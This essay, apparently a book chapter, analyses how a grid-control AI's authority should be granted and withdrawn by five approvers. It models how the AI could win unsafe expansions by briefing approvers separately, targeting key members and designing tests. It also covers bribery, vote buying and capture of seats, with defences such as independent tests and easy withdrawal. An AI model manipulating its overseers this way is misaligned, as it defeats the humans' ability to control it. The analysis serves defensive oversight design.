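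The AI can do better than 60% if it briefs the approvers separately. Suppose again that each approver consents at 50%, and that each judges only the evidence they personally receive. If the expansion is safe, the AI gives all five a favorable result. If it is unsafe, a 4-of-5 rule requires only four approvals, so the AI can give favorable results to four approvers chosen at random and an unfavorable one to the fifth. Each approver can receive a favorable result for at most three in seven unsafe expansions, or favorable results would no longer be convincing. Because the AI leaves out a different approver each time, it can get 15 in 28 unsafe expansions through (5/4 × 3/7). This raises its overall chance of consent to 67.5% (0.3 + 0.7 × 15/28). Under a 3-of-5 rule, the AI needs only three favorable results at a time, and the chance is 80%. If all five must approve, separate briefings leave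 the chance at 60%.

An approver could see through this by asking when her vote would matter. Her vote decides the outcome only if another approver has refused, which here happens only when the expansion is unsafe, so she should refuse despite her own favorable evidence. A simpler solution is for the approvers to share their results, since one unfavorable result among the five would prove that the expansion was unsafe.

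Separate briefings are another reason to make withdrawal easy. Suppose the five approvers are now only 30% sure that the AI is still safe, and each will let it continue if it can raise their confidence to 50%. If withdrawal takes four votes, the AI needs to persuade only two approvers, and with separate briefings it can always do so. If withdrawal takes two votes, it has to persuade four, and its chance of success falls to 67.5%.

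### Winning approvers one at a time

In practice, approvers talk to each other. In *Consensus Building*, Caillaud and Tirole study how the sponsor of a proposal can win a qualified majority by informing selected members of a group, who then sway the others. They call this a persuasion cascade. The sponsor does better when the members are more alike.

The grid AI, or the supplier on its behalf, might focus on persuading the auditor and say little to the regulator, who trusts the auditor's judgment. If the regulator and the consumer representative both follow the auditor, convincing the auditor produces three consents. This could happen even if everything the AI told the auditor was true. The company's procedure has approvers make their first judgments privately, so they can't see the auditor's judgment before making their own, but they can still guess what a respected colleague thinks.

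Unanimity doesn't guarantee five real reviews either. Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of Persuasion Toward Unanimous Consent*, consider a persuader who needs every approver to consent to an expansion that may be good for some of them and bad for others. If the evidence shown to each approver depends only on that approver's own interests, the persuader does best by giving the most demanding approvers high-quality information, others partial information, and some none. Those who get none simply consent, which can be rational because their consent matters only if the demanding approvers have consented too. A grant with five signatures might then reflect the scrutiny of only two people. The company could check for this by asking what each approver learned that the others hadn't.

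### Briefing together and testing separately

Defenses against persuasion can conflict with defenses against shared error. Briefing the approvers together stops the AI from telling each a different story, but it also means they all rely on the same source. Having them investigate separately reduces the risk of shared error but lets the AI target each approver individually.

The company can resolve most of this conflict by treating information from the AI differently from information from other sources. The table assumes a 4-of-5 rule, approvers who start at 30% and consent at 50%, and independent tests that are wrong 10% of the time. In each case, the AI chooses the presentation that wins the most consent.

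| What the approvers see | Unsafe expansions approved | Safe expansions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Separate presentations by the AI | 54% | 100% |
| One shared presentation by the AI | 43% | 100% |
| The shared presentation and one independent test that all five read | 13% | 98% |
| The shared presentation and a separate independent test for each approver | 4.8% | 100% |
| Separate independent tests only | 0.046% | 92% |

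Evidence that the AI didn't produce matters far more than how the AI presents its own. But even five approvers who each run their own test aren't fully protected if they also hear from the AI. The AI's best tactic is then to offer a test that unsafe expansions pass only one time in 21, so that a pass makes each approver 90% confident that the expansion is safe. If an approver's own test then fails, that confidence drops to 50%, which is still enough to consent, so all five approve even if all their own tests fail.

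The company could require approvers to refuse an expansion whenever their own test fails, whatever the AI has shown them. This brings the share of unsafe expansions back to 0.046%, but it also means refusing 8% of safe ones. Approvers should also finish their own tests and record a judgment before the AI briefs them, so that the briefing doesn't prime them as the first nurse's answer primed the second.

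Running five separate tests is expensive. It might mean five simulator studies of the same switching plans, and the consumer representative would need money to commission one. The tests must also be independent in substance. If all five studies use network data that the AI has cleaned and labeled, the AI has influenced every one of them.

### An opposing advocate

The company could also appoint someone to argue against every expansion. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, an opponent who could order any further test would remove the AI's advantage. Whenever the AI's test leaves the approvers just confident enough to consent, another test will sometimes lead them to refuse. The AI can secure only consents that no further test would overturn, so it gets approval only in the 30% of cases in which the expansion is safe.

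This works only if the opponent can run any test the AI can. A lawyer with a few weeks and no access to the model would mostly comment on the AI's evidence. A human opponent in a live debate would probably lose, since the world champions did. A second AI could match the first one's speed, but its supplier would decide how hard it argued. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that control persuasive systems could tilt contests by choosing which positions their models argue for. The opposing AI should therefore come from a different supplier, preferably one that gains nothing from a refusal.

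If the company pays an opponent to object, the opponent will object to everything, and the approvers may learn to ignore it. The company could instead pay for each flaw the auditor confirms, whether or not the approvers refuse.

### Limits on contact

Limiting the AI's speed and length made it only as persuasive as the coached debaters, but it still moved ratings by almost ten points, about 70% of its full effect. Replacing the conversation with a written message also leaves about 70%. Waiting reduces the effect more. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. But a delay achieves little if the AI can talk to the approvers again the day before the vote. Nobody has tested all these limits together.

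For the grid company, a reasonable version would let approvers send the AI written questions and let the AI give one short answer to each, with no more than a dozen checkable claims. All five approvers would receive the same answer. The auditor would check ten claims chosen at random. If 19% of the claims were false, the average in the 2025 study, the auditor would have an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.81¹⁰). The AI would have no contact with the approvers in the final month before the vote.

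These limits make it harder to learn about the AI, since a follow-up question can expose a weakness that a prepared answer hides. The auditor could keep the right to question the AI at length and give the other approvers a transcript. The AI can also reach the approvers indirectly. It talks every day to the dispatchers, whose opinion the approvers will ask for. The supplier's sales staff may use it to write their letters, and an approver's own AI assistant may run on the same model.

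A writer on an online forum has sketched a more ambitious limit, in an imagined conversation between a person and an AI in 2029. Before the person reads an essay, the AI reports a "manipulation factor" for it. The report covers who wrote the essay, how much AI work on human psychology lies behind it, how long AI systems have studied this reader, and how many essays the AI could choose from. Choosing one essay from a fixed set of ten million takes about 23 bits of selection, because 23 yes-or-no questions can pick one item out of roughly eight million. An AI that writes its own text has far more freedom. If it had only two suitable options for each word, a 51-word message would involve 51 bits of selection, and a 294-word message 294.

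The idea is attractive because it limits the AI's influence without anyone having to decide whether a given message is manipulative. But nobody knows how to measure most of these quantities, and the figures in the sketch are fictional. Counting bits can also miss the most important choices. In the persuasion model, the approvers receive a single bit, pass or fail, and the AI still doubles its chance of consent because it designed the test behind that bit. A limit on what the approvers read would have to cover the choice of trial season and substations as well as the wording of the report. The grid company could apply the principle by having the auditor pick trial conditions at random from a list the AI didn't write.

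### Approvers who can't follow the AI's reasoning

All these defenses assume that the approvers can recognize good evidence. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always relied on a similar unstated assumption, that overseers and the people they oversee have roughly comparable minds.

Rost uses a central bank as an example of oversight that works. The bank's decisions are hard to follow, but its officials must answer to legislators, whose economists can see whether inflation is on target, and politicians can replace the governor. If one check is weak, the others may still hold. Rost then imagines a superintelligent system with limited authority, a restricted field, periodic renewal votes, and humans who can override it. Its overseers can't understand its reasons, so they can't assess its answers or know when to stop it.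 These checks fail together because they all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the system.

For the grid company, this would be a shared error that no choice of approvers could remove. The engineer, the regulator and the auditor know different things, but that would not help if none of them could tell a sound argument by the AI from a clever false one. Participants who couldn't distinguish true claims from false ones in a 14-minute chat had a mild version of this problem, although they had no chance to look anything up.

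One reply is that people often judge experts by results. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have, even if they don't understand its reasoning. Rost considers this the most promising route, but objects that a far more capable system could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. It might also change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. The objection is weaker for a grid, where meters the AI doesn't control record every overload and power cut. Rost also suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcome. However, track records are less useful for the rare events that approvers care about most.

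Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one. The dispatchers might never have thought of a particular switching sequence, but a simulator can show that no line overloads at any step. Simulation can check a single plan but not a general mandate, because no simulator can run every situation the AI will face.

Rost separates reasoning that outsiders can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw it. A 2016 case illustrates the first problem: Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a sentencing program whose developer kept its method secret. Disclosure could have solved that problem, and better tools for inspecting AI models may solve similar ones. Today's grid AI probably has more of a problem with hidden reasoning than with reasoning people couldn't follow. Rost's stronger conclusions concern a system that doesn't exist yet, and it is unclear when they would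 begin to apply.

Critics could also call the argument circular, since it tests a superhuman system against standards that presuppose human minds. Rost answers that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so not everything fails them. But people run almost all of those institutions, which leaves open whether any much more capable system could pass. Rost acknowledges that a more permissive theory might be possible and that nobody has worked it out. Rost also thinks any workable arrangement would probably need several AIs to check each other, but their tendency to make the same mistakes limits how much this would help.

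Rost also requires that overseers be able to stop a system with the abilities they have. The grid company can meet this requirement by letting any two approvers withdraw the AI's authority without proving that something is wrong. If they had to win an argument with the AI first, it could keep its authority by being better at arguing.

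## Collusion among approvers and capture of their posts

Someone who can't persuade the approvers to expand an AI's authority can still bribe, threaten or replace them. Requiring approval from four of five people makes this harder, because one corrupt approver can't pass an expansion alone. The added difficulty depends on how much the four cheapest approvers would charge, whether they would report an offer, and who fills their seats when they leave.

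### The price of four consents

Suppose the grid AI's supplier would sell its consent for 1 unit of money, the chief engineer for 2, the consumer representative for 3, the auditor for 8 and the regulator for 20. The supplier's price is lowest because it already wants to approve. To pass an expansion that needs m consents, a buyer pays the m cheapest approvers. To block a withdrawal that needs votes from w of the n approvers, the buyer pays n − w + 1 of them, which leaves too few to pass it.

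| What the buyer wants | Approvers to buy | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Pass an expansion under a 3-of-5 rule | 3 | 6 |
| Pass an expansion under a 4-of-5 rule | 4 | 14 |
| Pass an expansion that needs the regulator, the auditor and two others | 4 | 31 |
| Pass an expansion under a 5-of-5 rule | 5 | 34 |
| Block a withdrawal that takes 4 votes | 2 | 3 |
| Block a withdrawal that takes 2 votes | 4 | 14 |

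If withdrawal took four votes, a buyer could keep a failing AI in charge by paying 3 units, much less than it cost to put the AI there. When withdrawal takes two votes, the buyer has to keep all four approvers loyal for as long as the AI has its authority.

Which approvers must sign matters more than how many. If the four signers must include the regulator and the auditor, buying an approval costs more than twice as much, even though the number of signatures stays the same. That is almost as much as it would cost under a unanimity rule, which would also give vetoes to the supplier, the chief engineer and the consumer representative.

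The cost of defeating a rule won't by itself deter a dishonest owner, though. If a unit is $100,000, the rule in the table that costs the most to defeat takes $3.4 million, and the owner expects to save $10 million a year.

### Buying votes for less

These sums assume that the buyer pays each approver's full price. Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2004) shows that a buyer may pay almost nothing. In his example, a developer wants three neighbors to sell her a green area they own together, on terms that would hurt all of them, and they decide by majority vote. She promises each neighbor a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss if that neighbor's vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbor then does better by voting yes whatever the others do, because a yes vote earns a penny and the compensation covers any loss it causes. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and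 the developer gets the land on her terms for three pennies in bribes.

The same trick works on any number of voters under any rule short of unanimity. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the buyer could get all five consents for five token payments instead of 14 units. An approver with a veto is always decisive when the proposal passes, so the buyer must pay that approver's full price. If the regulator and the auditor must both sign, the buyer owes them 28 units and can still get the other three consents for token payments.

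The trick works only if the buyer can see every vote and keeps her promises, and the approvers care only about the outcome, not about how they themselves voted. Dal Bó found that the buyer can't get the votes for free if voters suffer personally for a wrong vote whatever the result, such as through a bad conscience or a lost job, or if they can make binding agreements with one another to refuse. Approvers who must sign written reasons under their own names do face personal consequences, so the price of buying their votes is probably closer to 14 units than to five tokens.

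A buyer who can pay only for individual votes can still win for less than it costs to pay four approvers in full. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) models a buyer who wants to be certain of winning and committee members who each privately know how much they would dislike the outcome. Suppose the dislike is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the buyer bribes only four approvers under a 4-of-5 rule, each one is decisive, so she has to offer each of them 1 in case their dislike is that high, for a total of 4.

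If a briber pays all five approvers when four must accept, each can hope that the proposal will pass without them. Let v be the dislike of the most reluctant approver who accepts. An approver's vote is decisive when exactly three of the other four accept, which has probability 4v³(1 − v), and each bribe must exceed v times this probability. The product is largest at v = 0.8, where it is about 0.33, so the five bribes cost about 1.64 in total. Under unanimity every vote is decisive and the total is 5. With ten approvers and a threshold of eight, the same calculation gives about 2.4, so doubling the number of approvers raises the total by less than half.

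A 5–0 vote is weaker evidence than a 4–1 vote if the approvers share their sources. A buyer using either of these methods would also produce a 5–0 vote.

Threats can be even cheaper than bribes. In the model of *A Capture Theory of Committees*, a bribe and an equally large threat influence members equally, but the buyer prefers threats because she never has to carry them out if the committee gives in. A government that hints to all five approvers that they may lose their licenses, grants or contracts pays nothing if they give in.

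### Whether a second person keeps the first honest

Two people who could both gain from a lie might restrain each other, since each has a witness. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *Corrupt Collaboration*, tested this with 20 pairs of students in Germany, who played 20 rounds each. In each round, the first member rolled a die in private and typed in the result. The second saw that report, then rolled in private and reported too. If the two numbers matched, each earned that number in euros, and otherwise neither earned anything.

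Honest pairs would have matched about 16.7% of the time, but these pairs reported a match 81.5% of the time. People who played both roles alone reported one 54.9% of the time, so having a partner made lying more common. Half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds. In the five pairs where the first player always claimed a six, the second player always reported a match. Where the first player was less blatant, only five of 15 second players always reported a match. Obviously false reports by the first player seem to have encouraged the second player to lie.

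Pairs lied less when one player's pay was fixed. When the second player earned a fixed €1, pairs reported 8.3 matches in 20 rounds instead of 16.3. Fixing the first player's pay had nearly the same effect, although the second player decides whether the numbers match. Even 8.3 matches is more than twice the number expected from honest reporting, so some people lied purely for their partner's benefit. A repetition in Britain gave similar results, and doubling the stakes changed little. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that another team repeated the main version and found a smaller effect.

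The players in the experiment could not be caught, and their collusion cost only the experimenters money, whereas approvers who sign a false safety report face prosecution and may cause a blackout. The result on pay is still useful to the grid company. If the supplier earns more with each substation the AI takes over, a flat annual fee would remove some of its reason to collude. Paying the auditor the same amount whatever the vote would do the same for the auditor.

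*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora 2011) tested the two-person rule in a bribery experiment with 192 participants in Munich. A participant playing a firm could send up to 12 units to an official, who was offered triple that amount and could keep or reject it. An official who kept the money could then do the firm a favor worth 16 units, at a cost of 4 to the official and 24 to the public. The public was other participants or, in some sessions, a charity. In some versions, two officials decided together. If they disagreed, they voted again and then exchanged messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect.

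Each official in a pair had a veto. Single officials granted the firm's favor 25% of the time, so two officials who were each as corruptible and decided independently would both have granted it about 6% of the time (0.25²). Pairs granted it 47% of the time, or 42% when they had to split the bribe. The messages suggest that this happened because talk of profit crowded out concern for the public, and because pairs were better than individuals at seeing that a firm whose favor they granted would pay again in the next round.

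The experiment had no police, and the same people dealt with each other for ten rounds, so adding a second official probably works better in practice than it did there. The results are still another reason for the grid company's approvers to record their judgments before they talk, and a reason not to have the same five people deal with the same supplier for a decade.

*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the two-person rule to the briber's side. This made no difference when the bribery game was played once, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The supplier could therefore require two of its own people to approve any payment or gift to an approver's organization. The four-eyes principle is one of six examples in Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, a review of anti-corruption measures that critics have called costly, ineffective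 or even counterproductive.

### A supervisor who sides with the supervised

Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, revised and published in 1986) explains why an auditor, whose job is to find what a supplier would rather hide, may hide it too. In his model, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a supervisor inspects a sample and reports to the owner. If the owner can see every payment, the owner can easily get honest reports by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and paying the worker according to the report.

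This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly pay the supervisor. The worker loses money when the supervisor reports faults, so both can gain by agreeing on a good report and splitting the extra pay. If the owner has no other evidence of quality, the supervisor is then useless, and the owner would do better without one. Tirole expected most hidden payments to take forms other than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers against their superiors.

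Suppose the supplier gains $3 million if the approvers accept an expansion, and the auditor has found a serious flaw. If the auditor's fee is the same whether or not they report it, an auditor who cares only about money will stay silent for any secret payment. To outbid the supplier, the company may have to pay the auditor up to $3 million for reporting the flaw. It can usually pay less, because a secret favor is worth less to the recipient than it costs the giver. If half the value is lost, $1.5 million is enough. If the auditor finds such a flaw in one proposal out of ten, the reward costs an average of $150,000 per proposal, which is little compared with a $190 million blackout.

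As with a paid opponent, the reward should be for a confirmed flaw, not for a refusal. The company should also define in advance how serious the flaw must be, so that the auditor can't threaten to report trivial flaws unless the supplier pays.

Tirole pointed out two other remedies. If the owner eventually sees evidence of quality, the supervisor's pay can depend on it. The grid company could hold back a third of the auditor's fee until the AI has run through a winter, although rare failures may not show up by then. The owner can also replace the supervisor's judgment with fixed rules, which Tirole thought explained why organizations become bureaucratic. If the company sets the pass mark before the trial, a bribed auditor has less discretion over the result.

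### Taking over the seats

A buyer who pays approvers has to pay again at every renewal, so at 14 units a year, five years cost 70. If the buyer instead spends 20 units to put a friendly regulator in office for five years, and pays the supplier and the chief engineer 1 and 2 units a year, the total is 35, provided that the regulator also chooses the auditor. Two European parliaments illustrate how a group can take over the posts without changing the threshold.

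On March 23, 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The Act needed two-thirds of the deputies to attend and two-thirds of those present to vote for it. Hitler's party and its coalition partner held 340 of the 647 seats, or 53%.

After a fire in the parliament building in February, an emergency decree allowed the police to hold opponents without trial. None of the 81 Communist deputies could attend the vote, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were missing, most of them because they were in custody or had fled. The majority also changed the house rules to count deputies who stayed away without an accepted excuse as present, so that a boycott could not defeat the Act. Storm troopers stood in and around the hall. The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, and only the Social Democrats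 voted against.

Those 444 votes were more than two-thirds of all 647 seats, so the arrests did not create the majority by themselves, but they did make it harder for the remaining deputies to block the Act. In a full house, the Catholic Centre Party's 73 deputies could have blocked it by joining the left. With 109 deputies missing, it would still have passed with about 69% if the Centre had voted no and everyone else had voted as they did. The Centre's leaders had to decide, in a room full of armed men, whether to vote against the Act when their votes alone could no longer stop it. The Act was due to expire after four years, but by then a single party filled the parliament, which renewed the Act twice.

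In Hungary's April 2010 election, the Fidesz party and its ally won about 53% of the party-list vote but 263 of 386 seats, or 68%. The gap came mostly from the single-member districts, where they won 173 of 176 seats. They now had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, without having to arrest any deputies.

Hungary's previous constitution had required a four-fifths vote on the rules for drafting a new one. The new majority deleted this clause by a two-thirds vote, because repealing the clause did not itself require four-fifths. It also took over the nomination of Constitutional Court judges, which had required agreement between parties, and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. A new constitution followed in April 2011. The majority also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which emptied many senior posts at once. Courts later struck this measure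 down, but by then other people held many of those posts. The government maintained that voters had given it a mandate for these changes, and it had won the election under rules that its opponents had also accepted.

### How someone could capture the grid company's approvers

Hungary's two-thirds rule counted seats, and a party could win two-thirds of the seats with a much smaller share of the votes. The grid company's 4-of-5 rule has the same weakness. Under the criteria for choosing approvers, the regulator can pick the auditor from a list and manage the fund that pays the auditor. The chief engineer and the supplier already tend to favor expansion. A minister who wants the expansion and can appoint the head of the regulator may therefore gain both the regulator's and the auditor's consent with one appointment, for a total of four. Letting the consumer organization or a court choose the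 auditor would prevent this, as would drawing a name from the list by lot.

Shared owners can connect approvers without any appointment or bribe. If one investment fund holds large stakes in the grid company, the supplier and the audit firm, three of the five approvers answer to people who gain from the same expansion. The Ronin thieves needed to breach only one company's systems because that company could sign for another. An auditor listing who controls each key should also list the main shareholders.

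An owner can also remove or weaken an approver without dismissing anyone, much as the lower retirement age removed judges without accusing them of anything. The company might require a security clearance that it issues itself, abolish the consumer representative's seat in a reorganization, or cut the budget for technical advice. The signed grant should therefore fix the number of seats, the qualifications and the budgets, as well as the approvers' names.

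If the company counted only the approvers who took part, it could exclude two of the five and pass an expansion with three votes out of three. Requiring four signatures out of all five seats prevents this, because an absent approver then counts as a refusal. But absences also make withdrawals harder, because fewer approvers remain to supply the two votes needed. The company could treat a seat that has been empty for 60 days as a vote to withdraw. The owner would then have a strong reason to fill it, and an organization that left its seat empty on purpose would gain nothing it couldn't already get by voting.

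### Defenses and their costs

Staggered terms slow capture. If the regulator, the auditor and the consumer representative serve six-year terms that end two years apart, someone who controls every appointment needs two to four years to replace two of them. Replacing two is enough if the chief engineer and the supplier already agree. In that time, other people may notice, and elections may change the minister. Staggering doesn't help if the appointer can add seats, as happened to the Hungarian court.

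Tirole thought hidden deals tend to form in long relationships, which rotating approvers breaks up. He suggested that this helps explain why organizations hire outside consultants and rotate civil servants. The company would lose experience, though, and approvers who expect to leave soon may be thinking about their next job. Drawing approvers at random shortly before each vote makes it hard to bribe them early. If a buyer has paid four members of a pool of ten, a random panel of five will include all four only 2.4% of the time. If the buyer has paid six, the panel will include at least four of them 26% of the time. But a company may struggle to find ten people who understand its grid and don't work for it or its supplier.

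The cheap methods of buying votes require approaching every approver, so a duty to report offers makes them riskier. If each of five approvers has a 20% chance of reporting an offer, a buyer who approaches all of them will go unreported 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If a reward and legal protection raise each approver's chance of reporting to 40%, the buyer will go unreported only 8% of the time. These figures assume that approvers decide independently whether to report, and colleagues who like each other often don't. At Malmstrom, dozens of officers knew about the cheating on their tests and said nothing. An approver who has already taken money has little reason to come forward, so the company could promise leniency to the first one who does.

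**Secret votes** protect approvers from threats and make bribes risky for the briber, who can't check how an approver voted. They also prevent the public from checking. Dal Bó concluded that secret voting works better when voters mainly suffer from a bad outcome, and open voting when they mainly suffer from being seen to vote wrongly. This fits the common practice of secret ballots in general elections and recorded votes in parliaments. When he wrote, the European Central Bank kept its votes secret, while the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve published theirs.

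The grid AI's approvers would suffer little personally from most bad switching decisions, but a great deal if the public learned that they had approved one carelessly. By Dal Bó's test, they should therefore approve expansions openly. Separate signatures let the public see who approved, but they also let anyone buying approvals check who signed, and the reporting duty has to make up for that drawback.

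Votes to withdraw an AI's authority could be anonymous. If a buyer had paid four approvers not to withdraw it, any two of them could take the money and withdraw it anyway, and the buyer would not know which of them to punish. A threshold signature would hide who signed. A court could hold the names under seal, in case a rival supplier had paid for the withdrawal. Approvers could weaken this secrecy by proving how they voted, for example by recording the screen as they sign, so they would have to vote on devices that leave them no proof.

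These defenses offer little protection against a state willing to change the law. A government can abolish the regulator's seat, forbid outside audits or order the company to ignore missing signatures. A foreign auditor would be out of reach of domestic threats and could refuse to sign and explain why in public. The government could still expel the auditor, and it may legitimately object to a foreigner inspecting the controls of its power grid.
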